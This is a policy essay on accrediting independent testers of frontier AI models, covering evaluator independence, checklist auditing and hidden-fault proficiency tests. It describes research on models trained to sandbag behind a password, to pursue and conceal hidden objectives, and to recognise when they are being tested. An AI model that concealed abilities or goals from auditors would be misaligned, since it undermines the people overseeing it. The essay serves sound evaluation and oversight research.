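Developers can also weaken a test without influencing what the tester writes. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio got four, so it tested less than it had planned. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio published the number of days it had received, which is good evidence of its honesty, but disclosure didn't get it more time to test.

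Contracts can reduce the pressure somewhat. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, lets OpenAI ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But OpenAI still decides whether to invite Apollo Research back after the four months are over.

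Large consultancies face a different pressure, because evaluation may be a small part of what they earn from a developer. Suppose a consultancy makes $10 million a year from evaluating a developer's models and $100 million from helping businesses adopt them. A harsh report might put the larger sum at risk too, even if the developer made no threat. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

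Accenture has both evaluation and consulting business with Anthropic, and NPR reported that neither company's press release about the evaluation work mentioned the possible conflict. But losing access to Anthropic's unreleased models would barely affect Accenture's revenue, while METR would lose much of its reason for existing. Bringing in generalist firms would therefore replace some of auditors' dependence on access with dependence on consulting income.

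### Would the usual remedies work?

Koivula and Tlaie recommend limiting how long an assessor can work with one developer, as Britain does for auditors of listed companies. This might stop assessors from getting too friendly with the developer, and a new assessor might notice what the last one missed. But auditors in Gujarat misreported despite a three-year limit. A firm that has to leave one client needs to attract another, so a reputation for leniency still helps it.

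Rotation would also be less practical in AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and learning how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models probably takes at least as long. If only two or three organisations can assess a risk, they would just swap clients.

Banning evaluators from selling other services to the same developer would directly address the Arthur Andersen problem. After Enron collapsed, American law restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and AB 1405 already stops auditors from evaluating their own work. A full ban would probably make large consultancies choose between testing and consulting for a developer, and many would choose consulting because it pays better. That would remove some of the extra testers that accreditation was meant to bring in, but a test may not be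 worth much if the firm running it has ten times as much to lose by displeasing the developer. A ban also wouldn't reduce evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

Making auditors pay for harm they should have prevented has limited force, because a firm can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. California law defines a catastrophic risk from AI as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters. A specialist with $50 million in assets and insurance could pay at most 5% of that $1 billion. It would face the same threat of bankruptcy whether the damage was $100 million or $100 billion. Liability might also lead cautious firms to refuse the most important tests. One advantage of using large firms is that a company of Accenture's size has far more to lose.

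Liability also depends on what the auditor had a duty to do, which took the courts years to decide in the PIP case. Liability would probably work better as a penalty for specific misconduct, such as inventing results or hiding how little time a test took, than as compensation for any harm a model later causes.

The best-supported reform is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would both select and pay assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year in 2025. Five companies would then provide between $50 million and $250 million. It would cost about $88 million to pay 80 testers METR's highest advertised salary and give every campaign as much computing as METR's Hugging Face investigation used, so the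 fund could be large enough.

Who picks the testers matters at least as much as who pays them. If developers paid into a fund but still picked their own testers, they could keep picking lenient ones. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, help start it. The companies would need to stay out of individual appointments, or they could end up choosing their assessors as a group.

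Scholl also objects to random assignment, because it removes the competition that Fathom expects to improve testing. He is right that a simple lottery would do this.

But the Gujarat experiment combined random assignment with competition. Auditors couldn't win a factory's business by pleasing it, and in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A public body could do something similar by giving better testers more of the work. Suppose it asks three firms to examine models in which it has hidden ten faults, and they find nine, six and three. It could then assign each future test by lottery, giving the firms chances of 50%, 33% and 17%, in proportion to the faults they found.

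This depends on planting faults that resemble real dangers, and firms might learn to find planted faults and little else. It also needs more than one capable firm for each risk. If SecureBio were the only organisation able to judge a new biology test, a lottery would either pick SecureBio every time or sometimes pick a firm that couldn't do the job.

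## Does testing to a published standard become a checklist?

Even an auditor with no reason to please its client can test a model poorly by meeting the standard and doing nothing more. Accreditation makes this more likely because it depends on requirements that any two assessors would judge the same way.

Suppose an accreditation body is choosing between two rules for hacking tests. One requires a laboratory to run 100 listed tasks and keep the records. The other requires it to search diligently for dangerous abilities that nobody has listed. Any two assessors would agree on whether Larkfield had run the 100 tasks, but they could easily disagree on whether it had searched diligently, since one might accept three days' work and the other might want three weeks. The accreditation body has to treat applicants alike and defend its decisions, so it will probably choose the 100-task rule. Larkfield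 will then staff and price its work for 100 tasks to keep up with its rivals.

The result is checklist auditing, in which the auditor works through a fixed list and reports only on it. Every item may be worth checking, but the list can leave out the one that matters. Suppose the 100 tasks all involve flaws in software, and a new model solves only 5 of them, well below the developer's danger threshold of 20. The same model is extremely good at phoning a company's help desk, posing as an employee and getting a password reset. A criminal with the password doesn't need a software flaw. Larkfield's report is accurate and the model passes, but nobody has tested the ability that makes it dangerous, which a tester with a week to explore freely might have found.

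Customers may not know which kind of test they are paying for. Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that people often use terms such as auditing, red-teaming and evaluation interchangeably, and that the terms could lose their meaning.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year since July 2023 and post the results online.

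The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the software selects, divided by the same share for the most-selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched 391 employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the software.

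The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers software only if the software weighs heavily enough in the hiring decision, and each employer judges that for itself. If two employers use the same product, one may need an audit and the other may not. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether there should have been one.

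Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, would fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The posted results may therefore look good because employers chose which audits to publish.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024 and judged them incomplete as evaluations of bias, partly because of missing data. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom don't state their sex. Among the rest, it selects 160 of 400 men and 136 of 400 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.85 times the men's. If the other 200 are 100 men and 100 women, and it selects 40 of the men and 10 of the women, the true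 ratio is 0.73, and an auditor who correctly calculates 0.85 from the recorded data understates the disparity.

An overall ratio can also hide disparities at individual stages of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired. The kind of audit New York requires would have found no significant disparity. The researchers found five significant disparities when they followed applicants through each stage, including impact ratios of 0.76 in shortlisting for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

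Once the law defines what an audit must cover, auditors have little reason to do more, even if they can. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their audit company, Eticas, tailored its broader method to the law's requirements and turned it into software. They acknowledged the law's limitations, but an employer that needs only a legally required audit will probably buy the automated version.

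Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff made test calls about the law to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

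The department had its own enforcement workbook, but its reviewers hadn't used it. They would probably have caught more if they had gone through the list, which complicates the case against checklists.

### What EY and KPMG checked on social media

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The first round is useful evidence about accreditation because large accounting firms did much of the work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied four of the reports, which came out in late 2024: EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's audit of TikTok.

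The researchers compared how the auditors had checked three rules that depend on how an algorithm behaves.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform chooses content for them | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
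| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Said the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a European Commission investigation, and left age checks unexamined |
| No targeting based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers can't select sensitive categories | Pointed to contracts that say who is responsible for advertisers' data | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

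A platform could pass most of these checks and still break the rules. For example, TikTok might block every forbidden keyword while its algorithm inferred from people's viewing habits who was ill and targeted advertisements to them accordingly. The Facebook and Instagram reports were also nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two platforms differently.

The most worrying pattern is that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where the firm admitted that it lacked evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims that EY's public report didn't support with data. If clients get worse results when auditors admit to gaps in the evidence, clients will prefer auditors who sound sure.

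Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test the algorithm directly, for example by creating simulated teenage users and recording which advertisements they see. They have reason to distrust what platforms report about themselves. In research they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as an explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

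Their criticism is based only on the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing. They research simulated users, so they were likely to notice their absence. Later audits may have improved.

The EU's rules for these auditors require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leave the rest largely to professional judgement. The auditors used a general standard, ISAE 3000, whose techniques come from financial auditing: inspecting records, watching a procedure, interviewing managers. So a loosely worded standard doesn't guarantee an open-ended search, because auditors who lack a better method may fall back on the checks they already know.

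### Why fixed tests suit frontier models badly

A standard could make two laboratories' results agree by fixing the wording of the questions, the tools and the number of attempts, but both laboratories could then make the same error.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how far tests can underestimate a model that is sandbagging, or concealing what it can do. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI, trained some models to underperform on certain tests. Rewording the questions didn't reliably restore the ability, but training each of these models on a single correct answer restored it in full. An auditor following a standard that covered only prompting would have recorded the low scores as genuine.

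The problem grows when testers look beyond a single model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that "it's a mess" and that each step, from a model to the system around it and then to several AI agents working together, adds more sources of variation.

Published tests also go out of date, because models may be trained on the questions or become too capable for the tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored the virologists on SecureBio's test in the year the test came out. If a standards body takes a year to replace a test, about nine new Anthropic models could be tested on the old version, given the company's recent pace of releases.

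A fixed test is also easy to recognise, particularly for a model whose training data described it. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they think nobody is watching. A tester can disguise the test, but not if the standard fixes its wording.

Time pressure also pushes testers towards a checklist. Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems. That may be enough time to run a prepared set of tasks, but it leaves little to follow up on odd results.

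Testing can still be useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results mean much outside the settings of the test, but he also told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

### What a standard can still do

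Without a common method, a reader can't compare two models. If Larkfield gives one model 20 attempts at each task and its rival Brightmoor gives another model one attempt, the difference between the models' scores may come entirely from the number of attempts. A small set of shared tasks, run in the same way on every model, would at least show whether one model is better at those tasks than another. It would do little harm as long as nobody mistook it for the whole test.

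Rules on reporting are easier to defend, because they leave testers free to choose where to look. Stosz said "transparency is quite poor overall right now", and evaluators told NPR that no common standard governs what goes into their reports. Research on fairness audits suggests what such a standard might contain. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) sets out nine disclosures, each meant to prevent a particular misreading. For example, auditors would rerun their calculation with different random starting points to show how much the result varies by chance. None of the nine requires demographic data that the institution doesn't already have.

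A rule could similarly require a report on a frontier model to state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how many days the testing took, and whether the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested. Brightmoor could still run a five-day test, but it would have to disclose the test's length in its report.

A standard can also rule out tests that are too weak to be useful. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, from the research organisation RAND, explains that measures under EU law must be suitable for their purpose, which includes a minimum level of effectiveness. A regulator would have trouble meeting that condition if it made developers pay for tests that revealed nothing about risk.

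When a standard sets a minimum, companies tend to do no more than that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that legal duties encourage minimum effort. He told Jefferson Public Radio that they can also make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. He and his colleagues want audits to examine the incentives within AI companies as well as the technology, which is hard if staff see the audit as a formality. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries about the opposite case, in which companies that face no strong legal requirement test their models mainly to reassure the public.

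They could both be right. Some companies would test only for appearances if they had no legal duty to test, and many would do only what the law required if they had one. It therefore matters a great deal whether the legal minimum would be a useful test on its own, which it wasn't in New York.

### Judging testers by what they find

Instead of writing a detailed method, an accreditor could give each tester a model with a known fault and see who finds it.

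Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise like this in 2025. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model gave undeserved credit to answers that contained a poem, for instance, a language model could learn to add poems nobody wanted.

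Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Depending on their access, they could question it and observe its behaviour, examine its internals, or search its training data. Three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed.

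This exercise tests skill much better than a review of procedures does, because a team can't pass by keeping good records. But one model and four teams are too few to show what makes a good investigator, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who have learnt the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger version with 56 models, each having one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent did the investigating, so they could repeat each search 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each search, and it succeeded if any was right.

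With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. The best tool, which has another AI write many varied openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58%. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learnt from example conversations and had the stronger kind, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

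So a tester's score would depend partly on which models the organiser chose. With the right tool, Larkfield could look excellent on one set of models and barely competent on another. An organiser would need to mix several kinds of model and keep the mix secret.

### Could this work as a proficiency test?

A proficiency test needs an accepted value, and hidden-fault exercises can supply one for AI, even for a test of ability.

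Taylor and colleagues trained their underperforming models to do better when a prompt contained a secret password, so the organiser can measure the concealed ability directly. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks with the password and 30% without it. The organiser gives testers the model but not the password, takes 60% as the accepted value, and allows a spread of 5 points for competent testers. On the usual scale, a tester who reports 52% scores (52 − 60) ÷ 5, or −1.6, which is satisfactory. One who reports 35% scores −5 and fails. The password may not bring out everything the model can do, so a result above 60% isn't necessarily a mistake.

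The organiser also has to include harmless models. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have something to find, so an investigator loses nothing by suspecting every one. In the UK institute's exercise, two of the five models were underperforming, and the other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and no more than 50% confident that any harmless one was. They also had to give evidence that a referee could follow, so a lucky guess wouldn't count.

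The investigators lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. They missed one that was underperforming and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. These investigators were specialists, which suggests that an accreditor who demanded a perfect score would have nobody to accredit. A lower pass mark is reasonable, but customers then need to know how often an accredited tester is wrong.

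Five models are also too few to tell a good tester from a lucky one. With ten models and a pass mark of eight, a tester who guesses by flipping a coin has about a 5% chance of passing, while one who is right 80% of the time has only a 68% chance. With 30 models and a pass mark of 20, the guesser's chance is still about 5%, but the good tester's rises to 97%.

The larger test would take a lot of work. At 32 person-hours per model, as in the first phase of the UK exercise, testing 30 models would take 24 person-weeks, close to the 30 person-weeks assumed earlier for a full test of a real model. If 20 firms each took the test once a year, they would need about 11 full-time testers between them. The organiser would also have to prepare fresh models each time. Sheshadri and colleagues have published theirs, which helps research but lets any firm practise on them.

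It's also unclear how well a pass would predict success on a real frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to investigate than ones whose bad behaviour develops naturally, because the narrow training leaves traces. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident. Both groups based their main results on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than the models that most need testing.

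Finally, auditors must have the same access in the test as they will have on the job. Larkfield might earn its accreditation by finding every hidden objective when it can search the training data. If its first client then only lets it question the model, Larkfield will be in the same position as the team that failed.

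## Which designs could add testers without lowering the standard?

An official body could approve every firm that applies, or set requirements that only METR could meet. The proposals between those extremes differ in how many testers they would add, how they would check the testers' skill, how independent of the developer the testers would be, and how soon testing could start.

### Tiers, endorsements and levels of assurance

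In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. Individual auditors would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. Organisations would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality management. The paper's many contributors, who didn't necessarily endorse every claim, include people at METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions, all of which might want this accreditation.

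Under this scheme Larkfield, the imaginary certification firm, could hold an endorsement for cybersecurity but not for biosecurity, and any developer could see which it held. California's SB 813 doesn't require that distinction.

The programme would also offer extra training to academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. If 300 of them each gave four weeks a year, they would supply 1,200 person-weeks, a third of the 3,600 in the earlier estimate. But developers don't schedule releases around university terms, and all 300 would need security checks before seeing an unreleased model. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would give trainees a way to learn.

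An endorsement is only as reliable as the exam required to get it, and a practical exam in which candidates have to find hidden faults would reveal much more about their skill than a written one.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Who would do it |
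|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors question several versions of the model and see a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides | One evaluator or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors see some of the model's internals, read internal records and interview staff | Careless safety work, selective reporting and broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole |
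| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors have full access and can examine anything | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system, or collusion between several parties | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Auditors also inspect hardware and make surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several accredited teams, probably with government involvement |

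The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

The levels would make reports easier to compare. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1, while Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI look closer to AAL-2. A five-day test by Brightmoor, Larkfield's cheaper imaginary rival, would hardly qualify for any level.

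Even AAL-1 audits need experienced testers, though. The levels measure access and effort, and testers with little time and access depend more on skill. An inexperienced team could run every standard test at AAL-1 and honestly report finding nothing, when a better team would have found a dangerous ability in the same three weeks. Readers therefore need to know both the level of the audit and the endorsements of the people who did it.

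Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Auditing thirty releases a year at AAL-1 would cost $9 million to $18 million, compared with about $40 million for the 80 testers in the earlier estimate at METR's top salary. Even allowing for lower salaries, an AAL-1 audit probably involves less testing than separate campaigns in four risk areas.

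The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change, such as when a developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom, likewise argues that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. UKAS accredits a laboratory for four years, but a finding about a frontier model might hold for only a few weeks.

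### One engagement, two firms

In a second design, generalist firms do the process audits and specialists run the dangerous-capability tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms could work with specialists through subcontracts or in a consortium, with a lead auditor responsible for the entire audit.

Suppose a developer pays Larkfield $1.2 million for a three-month audit of a new model at AAL-2. Larkfield has no biologists, so it subcontracts the biological-weapons tests to Halewood, an imaginary nonprofit with eight virologists and model testers. Halewood designs the tasks, draws out the model's abilities and decides when testing is finished. Larkfield recruits the people who provide the human baseline, protects the hazardous material, and checks whether the developer has followed its own release procedure. "Flow-down" terms in the subcontract bind Halewood to the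 same duties of confidentiality and record-keeping that Larkfield owes the developer.

Halewood reports that the model solves 24% of the tasks, below the developer's limit of 35%, and the developer releases the model. A month later someone notices that the model's tool for searching scientific papers was broken during the test. With a working tool, the model solves 41%.

Larkfield, as lead auditor, is accountable for the error. It can claim against Halewood under the subcontract, but Halewood is a small nonprofit and may have little money or insurance. An accreditation body would want different explanations from the two firms. Halewood should have noticed the broken tool when it read the transcripts. Nobody could expect Larkfield's auditors to know that the right answer was 41%, but their job included asking who had checked the tools and looking for the record of that check.

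The contract should also specify who signs the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. To prevent this, Halewood could sign the biology findings and Larkfield the findings about procedures. Larkfield would also sign a statement that their combined work covers everything promised in the contract. If the main worry is what the model can do, the specialist should probably lead and hire the generalist.

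The public report could give the test dates, the model version and the tools the model had, and state that it solved 24% of the biology tasks. It could also state that the developer followed its release procedure for that model. It couldn't state that the model was safe, or that Larkfield had tested it for biological dangers. If nobody tested for hacking ability, the first page should say so.

Auditors also should not report a finding about one model as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, a developer might release a well-protected model to the public while its own staff use a more capable one with fewer safeguards.

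Splitting the work between generalists and specialists could save a lot of specialist time. Suppose a campaign takes specialists 30 person-weeks. If generalists took over 12 weeks of running tests, sorting transcripts and writing up, and specialists spent 3 weeks checking that work, the specialists' share would fall to 21 weeks. At 120 campaigns a year, that would reduce the number of specialists needed from 80 to 56. No new law is necessary, so firms could start as soon as they agreed on contracts.

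Large firms also have more clients. Under rules in other fields, an auditor's independence is in question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist that works only for five frontier developers can't stay below either limit, because at least one of them must provide 20% or more. Larkfield could easily stay below both, though consulting contracts with a developer it tests would again put its independence in question.

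### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB, a private nonprofit, in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget and standards.

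The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, usually concentrating on the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the team. They check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion when they signed it. Inspectors may find a serious deficiency even if the client's accounts turn out to be correct, because an auditor can reach the right opinion without enough evidence.

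The board reports that its inspectors found at least one deficiency of this kind in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the American arms of the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. These percentages overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors favor audits that are more likely to have problems. They are still sobering for anyone planning to accredit AI testers, because financial auditors have had detailed standards and regular inspections for two decades and still often sign off without enough evidence.

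Inspections may still help. Because some countries had refused to let the board's inspectors in, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't, in a 2016 study of auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly when someone might check their work.

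An AI version could start with the working papers. If two inspectors spent two weeks on each of 24 reports a year (a fifth of the 120 estimated earlier), the work would take 96 person-weeks, or about two full-time jobs. The inspectors could catch missing transcripts, broken tools and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. They would find it harder to tell whether a better tester would have got a higher score. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat some audits, which would show this but cost much more.

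Such a body would add no testers and would take a few experienced ones away from testing. Its advantage over accreditation alone is that inspectors see ordinary work for real clients, rather than work a firm prepared for its accreditation visit. As a private body, it could also pay more than a government agency.

An AI oversight board would still depend on politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress dropped the provision before the bill became law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that several governments appoint members of an AI oversight board, that its money come from varied sources, and that people from outside both the AI and auditing industries have significant representation on it. Funding could be difficult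 because, while thousands of listed companies help pay for the PCAOB, a levy on frontier developers would fall on perhaps half a dozen, any of which could leave the board short of money by refusing to pay.

Creating a body with legal powers would take a while. The PCAOB began limited inspections in 2003, about a year after Congress passed the law that created it, and passing a law is often the slower part. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how many auditors there are and how good their work is. Watchdogs without legal powers could begin now, but they couldn't demand confidential files.

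### Conditions that evaluators set for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has already published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, payment mustn't depend on the result, and evaluators should be free to choose their methods. They must also disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have adopted the standard.

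The standard doesn't directly add testers. It might help existing testers do more if they all refused to work on worse terms, because a developer that wanted a respected tester's name would have to offer enough time. So far they haven't all refused, since SecureBio went ahead with testing GPT-6 Astra despite having only four days.

The forum's September letter asks for more when evaluators work inside a company. It says they should have full editorial control, the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and prompt, unfiltered access to the company's board. The company should redact reports only for limited reasons and within a set time. Evaluators should also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding even if their findings are unwelcome.

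The letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but none of its five conditions protects the staff who take part. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator with a building pass will learn less from staff who are afraid to speak.

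AEF-1's rules on independence also have gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. It adds that the standard requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the developer owns them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. California's AB 1405 closes some of these gaps, but probably not for most dangerous-capability tests.

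An earlier post, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces connections among the forum's 12 members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, and Dattani's roles don't show that anyone softened a report. But OpenAI chose both METR and Transluce as assessors, and agreement between two organisations with close ties is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones.

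Strict rules on personal ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts will probably have had professional contact with the people they assess. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but couldn't lead the audit. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any they held.

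AEF-1 also does little to screen out unskilled testers, since a firm could disclose its funding, insist on 20 days and still test badly. Existing evaluators have a commercial interest in conditions that newcomers find hard to meet, so an accreditation body that adopted AEF-1 should have people outside the forum review it.

### Government testers for the most sensitive work

Governments could keep some tests for themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, AIES conference on AI and ethics, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants.

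They argue that the choice between public and private testers depends on the danger and the market. A public body is usually more independent than an auditor that wants its client to rehire it, but it hires staff more slowly and is harder to expand. Independence matters more when mistakes could hurt outsiders, the auditor must see sensitive information, or a company's claims are expensive to verify, while the ability to expand quickly matters more when there are many companies to audit. Frontier AI could cause severe harm but has only a few developers, so a public tester might keep up even if it grows slowly.

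The cases broadly fit this pattern. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies help collect the evidence, judge it themselves and check any other auditors. But the comparison can't show that public auditing works better. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which arrangements governments had chosen, not how well those arrangements performed, and that they estimated some factors roughly, using the number of news search results to gauge public concern, for example.

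For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could audit governance and security, and run tests that only prompt the model. Assigning prompt-only tests to private firms is doubtful, because testers with shallow access still have to draw out a model's abilities, and a wrong answer about biological weapons does the same harm whether or not the tester could see inside the model. The subject of a test seems at least as good a guide to who should run it as the depth of access it needs.

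Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, though they call this a first, rough approximation. The figure is well above the earlier estimate of 80 testers, partly because a public body would also write testing methods and supervise private auditors.

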